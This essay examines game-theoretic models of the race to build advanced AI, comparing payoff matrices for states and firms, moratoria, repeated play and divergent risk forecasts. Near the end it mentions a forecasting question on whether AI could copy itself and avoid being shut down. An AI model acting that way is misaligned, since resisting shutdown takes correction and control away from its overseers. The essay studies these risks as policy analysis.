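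Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, prompted the post by writing that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The post's author replies that a threshold of 50 percent makes sense only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The reply is right about the threshold, but Ash's main worry was that a rival might build in secret. He wrote that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and that each side holds back because the other could fire in return. With superintelligence, building and firing are the same act, so a country that refrains has no means of retaliating.

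The post uses separate payoff matrices for building and firing nuclear weapons. Building a bomb reduces a state's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival. A state that arms alone gets 1 and its rival gets −2, while if both arm they get −1 each, which makes building a Prisoner's Dilemma. Firing is a Stag Hunt. A state that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2, while peace is worth 0. If the other side is going to strike anyway, striking as well is worth −4 and holding fire −5. The author thinks AI resembles the firing game when *p* is high, but the resemblance is in the order of the payoffs, and Ash's point concerns their size. A state that loses a nuclear exchange can still make the attacker suffer, which is why the attacker hesitates. In the LessWrong model, only the danger of its own system makes a lone developer hesitate.

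The author also assumes that the loser's system can do no harm, because a superintelligence that arrives first can stop or defeat any later one. Without this assumption, developing can be a mistake even when the rival develops too. Suppose each system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. If both states develop, the chance that at least one system causes it is 36 percent, and each state's expected payoff is −3.24. Refraining alone is still worth −2.6, so refraining is dominant and the game is Harmony. With these payoffs, the game is a Stag Hunt only when *p* is between 10 and about 11 percent. The author accepts in a comment that Harmony could cover the upper part of the range if a loser's AI can also cause doom.

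### If both refrain, somebody still builds

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, refraining means only not accelerating, so AGI gets built in every cell of the matrix. The country that gets AGI first receives payoff A, and the other receives payoff B, since it still benefits from using the technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for the added danger of accidents, misuse or war.

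With A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, one country's payoffs are:

| One country's payoff | Rival refrains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **Refrain** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Develop** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

The 6 in the top left is an even chance of 10 or 2. The 8 in the bottom left is a 75 percent chance of 10 and a 25 percent chance of 2. By developing against a rival that refrains, a country raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. Developing therefore pays when

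(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*.

Here the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If *c* is 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which developing alone yields 7, both refraining 6, both developing 5 and refraining alone 3. If *c* is 3, the game is a Stag Hunt, because developing alone yields 5, less than the 6 from both refraining, while both developing yields 3 and refraining alone 1. When the rival develops, *c* is lost either way, so developing always yields 2 more than refraining.

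In this model, how bad losing is helps determine which game the players are in. If *c* stays at 3 but the losing country ends up dominated, so that B is −10 instead of 2, the left side becomes 0.25 × 20, or 5, and the Stag Hunt turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma. The same change did not affect the threshold in the LessWrong model, because two states that refrained there were safe from each other. In RAND's model, two countries that refrain are still racing, only more slowly, and each loses half the time, so a country that fears losing has a reason to hurry even if it is certain that its rival won't.

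Refraining also carries no catastrophic cost in the matrix, since *c* covers only the danger that haste adds. If AGI on the baseline path brought a further risk with an expected cost of 5, every payoff would fall by 5 and both countries would choose as before, even if they would have been far better off with no AGI. The model can therefore help two governments decide how fast to go but not whether to stop, although Abraham and colleagues offer it as a neutral framework for the debate about racing.

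Their *c* is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so *k* is again 0. They list this among the assumptions that future work might change. At *c* = 3, the game is a Stag Hunt. If the second country to accelerate adds another 3 to the cost, both developing is worth 0 and refraining alone is worth 1, so the game becomes Harmony. Two of the three models therefore give pessimistic results partly because they assume that a second developer adds no danger.

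The value of speed is uncertain too. Abraham and colleagues mention that a country that follows might profit from the leader's work, and that hasty development could cause small accidents, a public backlash and delay. The first would narrow the gap between A and B. The second would raise *x*, and if *x* were 0.4 instead of 0.25, the left side would shrink from 2 to 0.8, and even a *c* of 1 would be enough to make this a Stag Hunt. (In a version with many rounds, what the countries earn on the way to AGI counts as well.)

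### A pause that someone can still win

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two self-interested states could keep a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that pauses (refrains) moves more slowly but can still get superintelligence first, and if it does, it is certain to keep control. A state that races (develops) is more likely to come first but has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it does. In their formulas, somebody always gets superintelligence, even when both states pause, so the moratorium is closer to a slow and careful race than to a permanent ban.

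A safe win has a payoff of 1 and catastrophe a payoff of −*C*. A state that loses to a rival who keeps control gets 1 − *m*, where *m* is the winner's advantage (*W* in Roussel and colleagues). When *m* is 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on technological uncertainty, which makes the better or faster state less sure of victory.

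Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1. If both refrain, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that develops alone wins 82 percent of the time, by the formulas in their appendix. The payoffs for three values of *C* are:

| *C* | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
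| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

The first change comes when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, developing alone yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than the 0.5 a state gets when both refrain, so a state does best to refrain if its rival does. The second change comes at about 8.9. A state that refrains while its rival develops still wins 18 percent of the time, always safely, and gets 0.182 − 0.123*C*. Developing too would give it 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which is lower when *C* is above 8.9. Refraining is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes it dominant.

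The LessWrong model has no such second threshold (unless catastrophe is certain), because a state that refrains there cannot win. Its restraint does not change the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, if one state refrains alone, there is still an 18 percent chance that a safe system comes first, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12. A state will accept a much lower chance of winning in exchange for this small reduction only if it considers catastrophe very bad.

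Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race; the Prisoner's Dilemma is one case of it. In Trust, both racing and pausing are stable, as in a Stag Hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. The fourth, Subversion, arises only between unequal states. For example, if the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speed and *C* is 2, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, because it would still win 62 percent of the time against a rival that races. The laggard races, because doing so raises its own chance from 12 to 38 percent, so the leader's restraint makes it easier for a reckless rival to win. The laggard finds the gamble too dangerous only when *C* rises above about 3.6.

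The formulas also show how much a smaller winner's advantage or greater uncertainty favours a pause between equal states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | *C* at which a pause answers a pause | *C* at which refraining is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty has a strong effect because it reduces what a racer gains by cutting corners. When uncertainty is 0.2, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. Roussel and colleagues interpret uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but their formulas always produce a winner, so it works more like luck in the race.

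The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable number to take from such answers, but the researchers were not estimating the risk from a state that races to develop AI, let alone comparing it with a pause that removes the risk completely.

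The same 15 percent also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk is 30 percent instead, the first threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.6, as expected. But the second rises from 8.9 to about 21, because a state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost in speed, and a rival that holds back has almost no chance of winning. The figure of 21 therefore doesn't apply if a government thinks racing has become more dangerous but not faster.

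The threshold of 1.6 and the ratio of 9 to 1 in the LessWrong example are on scales with different zero points, so comparing them directly does not show that a pause is easy to justify. Roussel and colleagues give 0 to a state that a rival dominates, while the LessWrong post gives 0 to a world in which nobody builds and −1 to a dominated state. On the LessWrong scale, a *C* of 1.6 becomes a *D* of about −4.2. At a risk of 15 percent in the LessWrong model, *D* must reach −5.7 before a state will answer restraint with restraint. The modest gap between −4.2 and −5.7 exists because a lone developer in the model of Roussel and colleagues can still lose.

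If losing is worse, with *L* at −3 instead of −1, the order of the two thresholds reverses. The LessWrong threshold stays at −5.7, since nobody loses if nobody builds. The threshold for the pause falls from −4.2 to about −9.4, because a state that joins the pause accepts an even chance of defeat when it ends. People who fear a rival's victory above all should therefore find a ban easier to accept than a pause that leaves the race unfinished, provided they can trust the other side to keep to the ban.

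*The Selfish Moratorium*, an account of the model for general readers, concedes that the major powers' investments and rhetoric suggest they still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. But Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes the more than 30,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people take catastrophe seriously, but not how bad governments think it would be compared with losing to a rival, which is what *C* measures.

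### The case for racing

Some people think losing would be worse than the numbers so far reflect. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

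Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, because billions of automated scientists would be designing the leader's weapons. Even nuclear missiles might not protect the country that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly.

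Defeat might also last forever. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who may turn on them, but a ruler with obedient robots, total surveillance and accurate lie detectors would not have to worry about coups or uprisings. Aschenbrenner fears that the Chinese Communist Party could use such power to impose its rule abroad and make it permanent at home. He thinks the party has a realistic chance of gaining that power because China can make adequate chips, has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and can steal American algorithms or finished models.

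He expects superintelligence to bring extreme dangers, and he wants a lead long enough to spare, say, six months for safety, but he rejects a treaty. He argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what they could gain from it, so each would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would suspect the other of the same.

This argument is stronger than the Prisoner's Dilemma version because it works even in a Stag Hunt. It combines a very bad *L* with a low chance that the rival will refrain. In the LessWrong model, at *p* = 20 percent and *L* = −9, a state should refrain only if it is 80 percent sure that its rival will too, and Aschenbrenner gives reasons to doubt that any inspection could give it that confidence. A careless rival further strengthens the case for racing. If *L* is again −1, but the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the more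 careful state wins and 40 percent if its rival does, the confidence the careful state needs in order to refrain rises from 44 to 62 percent, because racing now also lowers the risk of catastrophe.

Others who oppose a halt put more weight on the benefits and less on the danger. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, calls many of the worst risks speculative and the benefits already tangible. Its earlier *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) recommends auditing high-risk systems and monitoring incidents instead of a ban. If ITIF is right that *p* is very low, a state should develop even if it trusts its rival completely. Evidence of danger would weaken this argument but leave much of Aschenbrenner's intact.

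### Would the winner dominate?

The case for racing depends on a large gap between winning and losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gap is so large, partly because AI may progress in many small steps, rather than reaching a single level that gives its owner power over everyone below it, as people often imagine. If a country at step 30 can dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29, being first is worth little unless the lead is large.

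A long lead may be hard to get. Some researchers expect diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which would make it harder to push ahead than to catch up. A country that is behind can also train its own system on the answers of the leader's system or, more easily, steal the leader's system. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Military power may also depend on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which a country with advanced AI would still have to manufacture.

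Aschenbrenner agrees that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories as they are and steal their work, but he treats this as a reason to secure them and hurry, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat it as a reason to expect less from winning. Both sides can be right about current security and still disagree about whether it will improve in time. If it does not, the United States would be spending heavily and accepting more danger for a lead that China can copy.

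They admit that none of these doubts is conclusive. AI might help companies defend themselves, and better algorithms might let a leader pull away even if extra computing power brings diminishing returns. They claim at most a modest reduction in *W*. In the LessWrong model, halving *W* to 0.5 while *D* stays at −9 lowers the risk threshold from 10 percent to about 5 percent. This would change the decision of a state that puts *p* at 7 percent but not of one that puts it at 2 percent.

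### If the rival will build anyway

The most common objection to a halt is that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped. ITIF makes this argument against the Sanders-Casar bill. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, wrote in 2025 that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to Alibaba's plans for superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* adds the precedent of the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

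As Conitzer suggested, this is the reasoning of a Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, where China's choice would make no difference to the best decision. The biological weapons treaty fits this reading, since a broken promise is evidence about how far to trust the next one.

The objection is also aimed at the cell of the matrix in which the United States refrains alone, which few campaigners recommend. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone and calls for an international regime to verify that nobody builds superintelligence. Such a regime depends on inspectors catching a cheat early enough for the other side to respond. ITIF's objection to a national ban does not address whether they would, but Aschenbrenner does when he claims that breaking out would be too easy.

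If the rival really is certain to develop, though, the best response in both the LessWrong model and RAND's is to develop as well. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the result a "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. With the LessWrong payoffs and a *p* of 50 percent, each government would expect a payoff of −4.5 from the race. They would also be in a Stag Hunt, and each would develop only because it was nearly certain that the other would. If either thought the other more than 11 percent likely to refrain, it would do better to refrain too.

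The conclusion is weaker if refraining reduces the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that thinks catastrophe bad enough should pause even if its rival is racing, and the same is true if every additional system brings its own risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Their matrix favours racing in that case, but it does not reflect their view that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance.

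They deny that the case is realistic. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Alibaba's plans are evidence against this, but they are not government policy. A rival that is visibly racing may also be mistaken about its interests. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player, no matter how many players are doing it.

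A state that refrains can also try to deter its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. In the LessWrong example with *p* at 5 percent, developing alone is worth 0.5. A threat that lowers the developer's payoff by more than that, on average, turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. But the threat may not last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without the huge data centres that make good targets. If projects became hard to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left.

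Their main reply is that the rival's choice depends partly on one's own. A country that announces a race gives its rival a reason to fear domination and to conclude that mutual restraint is hopeless. The prediction that the rival will build anyway can then come true because people acted on it. A matrix in which both players choose once, without seeing what the other does, cannot represent this effect.

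## When the choice is made repeatedly

Countries and companies revisit the decision to develop AI with every budget and every new model, and they can often see what a rival has done in the meantime. A player who expects the rival to respond may hold back for that reason alone.

Suppose companies A and B play their original Prisoner's Dilemma many times, and each threatens to develop forever if the other develops even once. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. A company that develops while the other refrains gets 10 instead of 6 in that round, then 2 instead of 6 in every later round. It gains 4 once and loses 4 in each later round, so developing first leaves it worse off on average if each round is more likely than not to be followed by another.

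The threat fails if both companies know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for cheating in that round, so both will develop in it. They then have nothing to lose by developing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Restraint can last if the companies don't know which round is the last and care enough about the future. This follows from the folk theorem.

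### A prize that ends the game

AGI complicates this because it arrives only once. In the repeated version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues give AGI a fixed chance (written here as *h*) of arriving in each round. If it arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot matrix and the game ends. If it doesn't, each country receives an interim return, such as income from ordinary AI progress, and chooses again.

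The earlier RAND example with *c* at 1 is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a country that develops alone gains 2 from its better chance of being first and loses 1 to the added danger. The calculation here assumes for now that interim returns are the same whatever the countries do. A country that cheats gains the 2 only if AGI arrives in that round, so the expected gain is 2*h*. Both countries develop from then on, and the cheater loses 1 to the added danger whether AGI arrives in that round or later. The threat therefore sustains restraint if 2*h* is less than 1, which means *h* is below 50 percent.

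Interim returns change the calculation. Let *s* be a country's return per round if both refrain, *b* if both develop and *a* if it develops alone. Restraint holds when

*h*(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + (1 − *h*)(*a* − *b*) is less than *c* + (*s* − *b*)(1 − *h*)/*h*.

The left side is what a cheater gains in the round it cheats, and the right side is what it loses from the permanent race that follows. The fraction (1 − *h*)/*h* is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives, which is 9 when *h* is 10 percent.

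A prize of this kind weakens the usual argument that repetition encourages restraint, for two reasons. A country that cheats may win before its rival can respond. And a long future normally gives a cheater more to lose, but here the prize comes only once, however long the wait, so only the returns earned before then accumulate. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, restraint can last if both countries earn more in the meantime by refraining than by developing.

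Developing could instead raise a country's income, since faster progress brings better products. Suppose a country earns 0.1 more per round when it develops, alone or alongside the other, than when both refrain. Restraint then holds only if *h* is between about 12 and 43 percent. Below about 9 percent, the extra income lasts so long that both countries prefer the race, and the game is effectively Deadlock. If developing earns 0.2 more per round, the threat fails at every value of *h*.

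The model also keeps *h* the same in every round and whatever the countries choose, although acceleration would presumably bring AGI sooner. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work let *h* change over time, which would matter a great deal. In the earlier case of equal interim returns, if both countries foresee a date after which *h* will stay above 50 percent, restraint must break down by then. A threat to race afterwards therefore no longer deters anyone in the round before, and restraint unravels back to the first round, as it does with a known last round.

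### Keeping pace with safety

The most detailed recent model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), has no final prize. Two firms can each set their speed of development anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment, and each immediately sees what the other does. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

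There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate either stays constant or rises with the more capable firm's distance above the threshold. If the firms pause, the danger continues until safety catches up with capability.

Racing corresponds to developing, and pacing to refraining. A firm that paces advances at speed *g*, the same speed as safety. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, *β*, with its rival's, so if both advance by the same amount, both earn more. Only the leader's capability affects the danger, so a second firm at the same level adds no danger, as when *k* is 0.

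To see what changes when each firm can watch its rival, suppose first that each must choose once and for all between racing and pacing. The payoffs below are not in the paper but follow from its formulas, with *α* at 2, *β* at 1, *g* at 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a disaster rate that is the same at any distance above the threshold. The numbers are illustrative, and the discount rate makes the firms very impatient.

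| Disaster rate | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game if they choose once | Equilibrium if they watch and respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.31 | Deadlock | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | Stag Hunt | Pacing only |

The boundaries between the rows are at disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5, so they gain if the disaster rate is lower than that. If one firm races while the other paces, its profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1, because its rival is no further ahead than before. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm wants to race alone but would regret a race between both. (When the disaster rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant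 rate that would make racing equally valuable.)

If the firms can respond immediately, a firm that speeds up cannot gain a lead, because its rival will speed up too. The threat of a permanent race therefore sustains pacing once both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, which happens at 0.5. But racing also remains an equilibrium up to 1, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only falls behind. Between 0.5 and 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a problem of trust, much like a Stag Hunt, in which each firm will pace only if it expects the other to.

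Above 1, racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium. The leading firm controls the danger, so it gains by slowing to a safe speed for a while, even if its rival keeps racing to catch up. In the one-shot game, by contrast, a firm that commits to pacing against a racer loses its lead and soon has no influence over the risk.

Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less by pacing when the safe speed is higher. If *g* rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a disaster rate of 0.75 move from the middle region to the one where only pacing survives. Making a given overshoot less dangerous lowers the disaster rate, which makes racing more attractive. Research that lets firms move faster safely could therefore encourage pacing, while research that makes recklessness more survivable could encourage racing. Patience also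 favours pacing if the danger grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, riskier stages of a race.

Pacing also has to begin before capability gets too far ahead of safety. When safety is far behind, even firms following the pacing strategy race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster. With the numbers in the middle row, two equal firms would pause only if safety could catch up in less time than a racing firm needs to raise its profits by a fifth while its rival stands still. More patient firms would wait longer.

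### What a rival cannot see

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice until later that one has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the system earns no profit and causes no danger, but the rival cannot see it, so a firm that cheats builds a lead that the rival never closes.

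In the middle row of the table, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, the same as when both race, and 0.44 if the rival never notices, the same as developing alone. By the paper's formula, pacing can be sustained only if the lag before the rival notices is shorter than the time a racing firm needs to raise its profits by about 70 percent. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore the extreme case in which the rival never notices. At a disaster rate of 0.25, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, while at 1.5 pacing can be sustained whatever the lag. But with any lag at all, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however high the disaster rate.

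Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased systems. Firms might want such evaluators out of self-interest, because a company that can prove it is pacing gives its rival less reason to race. Abraham and colleagues also consider verification essential in the repeated game, since a country cannot punish cheating it does not detect.

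Detection is less clearly helpful when stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that a firm that stops cannot restart, and that the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, the race goes only a limited distance, because a firm that stops at the right moment knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection makes stopping alone more attractive, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If firms suspect that their rival might never stop, a modest improvement in detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

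*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, so extinction is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. The assumption makes the regions with pacing more impressive, since even owners indifferent to everyone else would hold back there. It also makes the racing region more worrying, because the firms in the first row of the table are both better off racing and face no dilemma between themselves, while everyone else bears a risk that the firms' profits don't compensate them for.

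### A loss that both players share

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. The paper formalizes the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute described. In the model, two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Deploying corresponds to the choice to develop.

With *W* again standing for the prize and *p* and |*D*| for the risk and cost of catastrophe, let *I* be the leader's investment and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The payoffs are:

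- leader: (1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*| − *I*
- follower: *S*(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|

The expected loss, *p*|*D*|, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), leading is better whenever (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *I*.

Suppose *W* is 10, *p* is 50 percent, |*D*| is 30 and *I* is 1. The leader expects −11 and the follower −15, so each country wants to lead. If |*D*| rises to 300, the payoffs become −146 and −150, and leading is still better by 4. At either value of |*D*|, a country would deploy for any prize above 2. With |*D*| at 30, however, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 32. Tan's suicide region is the range of prizes from 2 to 32, and it extends from 2 to 302 when |*D*| is 300. It widens because countries deploy in the same cases as before, but more of those deployments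 have a negative expected payoff.

A higher probability of catastrophe discourages deployment a little, because the prize becomes less likely, but the severity of the catastrophe has no effect. At a *p* of 90 percent, the lower limit rises from 2 to 10.

Conitzer's flammable house follows the same logic, but his matrix also has a cell in which neither tenant lights a candle. If both countries could hold back and get 0, leading would be a mistake because it yields −11. Including that cell makes the game a Stag Hunt. Tan deliberately leaves that cell out, arguing that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, while in his own model the rival's acceleration is already the default.

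His comparison with nuclear weapons resembles Ash's and shows how much depends on this. A country that does not strike can expect peace, worth 0, so the prize needed to justify a first strike is (*I* + *p*|*D*|)/(1 − *p*), which rises with the severity of a failed strike. The same formula gives 32 in the AGI example. The two cases differ only in what happens to a player who waits.

The cancellation also requires that waiting have no effect on *p*. Tan assumes that more time for research makes AGI safer, but he compares leader and follower as if AGI would arrive at the same moment either way. Suppose a country waits, and this delays deployment enough to lower *p* from 50 to 45 percent. With |*D*| at 30, following is worth −13.5, still worse than leading. With |*D*| at 300, following is worth −135 against −146 for leading, so the country should wait. The severity of the catastrophe therefore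 affects the decision again, and in this example waiting is better once |*D*| exceeds 80.

Tan considers a country that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Its reason to lead grows with |*D*|, so the countries that fear catastrophe most may race hardest. By the same formula, a country that trusts its rival's precautions more than its own has more reason to let the rival go first as |*D*| grows, though few governments are likely to see themselves that way.

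Other models support parts of this argument. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and once the market exceeds a critical size they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value. But according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the same model implies that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. This does not apply when the rival deploys regardless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, particularly when the firms' technologies are closely correlated. Firms may also wait too long, they find, hoping to learn from a rival's experiment, but a firm can benefit from waiting in this way only if it survives the experiment.

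### What depends on the single move

The conclusion that both players must develop in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends heavily on each moving once, without seeing the other's choice. It fails in the RAND model when AGI is not imminent and racing brings little extra income, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model when rivals notice acceleration quickly. Repetition affects Deadlock less, because when the danger is low enough that both players prefer a race, watching each other gives them no reason to stop. Even where restraint has become possible, players still need to trust each other, since a race usually remains an equilibrium.

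The advice to develop if the rival certainly will is less reliable than it appears in the matrix. It holds in Tan's model, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a leader should slow down if the danger is great enough, even with a determined rival behind it.

Much of the disagreement between these models is about whether the race has a finish line. If AI improves gradually and a country that falls behind can catch up, responses have time to work. If one deployment decides the outcome, the final decision is very close to the single move in the matrix, and expecting it can undermine restraint long before it comes. Better monitoring might not help in that case. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while both countries are far from AGI, but a country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

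He therefore proposes to combine inspections with an agreement to share the prize. If the two countries split it equally, neither has any reason to finish first. In the example with |*D*| at 30, the leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two countries together only if the follower received about 48 percent of the prize. It is hard to see who could enforce such a promise against a country that had just gained decisive power over everyone else.

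## When the players believe different forecasts

Nearly all the matrices so far use the same forecast for both players. But as Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the danger they perceive, and two governments can perceive very different dangers in the same technology.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why people disagree about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which paid for the study) and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions,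 and the other two were experts. The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics, so the final medians differed by a factor of about 167. The sceptics had little to do with the small drop on the concerned side. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after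 the release of GPT-4.

The two groups understood each other well enough to summarize each other's arguments. They agreed that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent). They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

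Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. Much of the rest seemed to come from deeper assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

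This stubbornness is common when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint projects with their critics. Only about 34 percent reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

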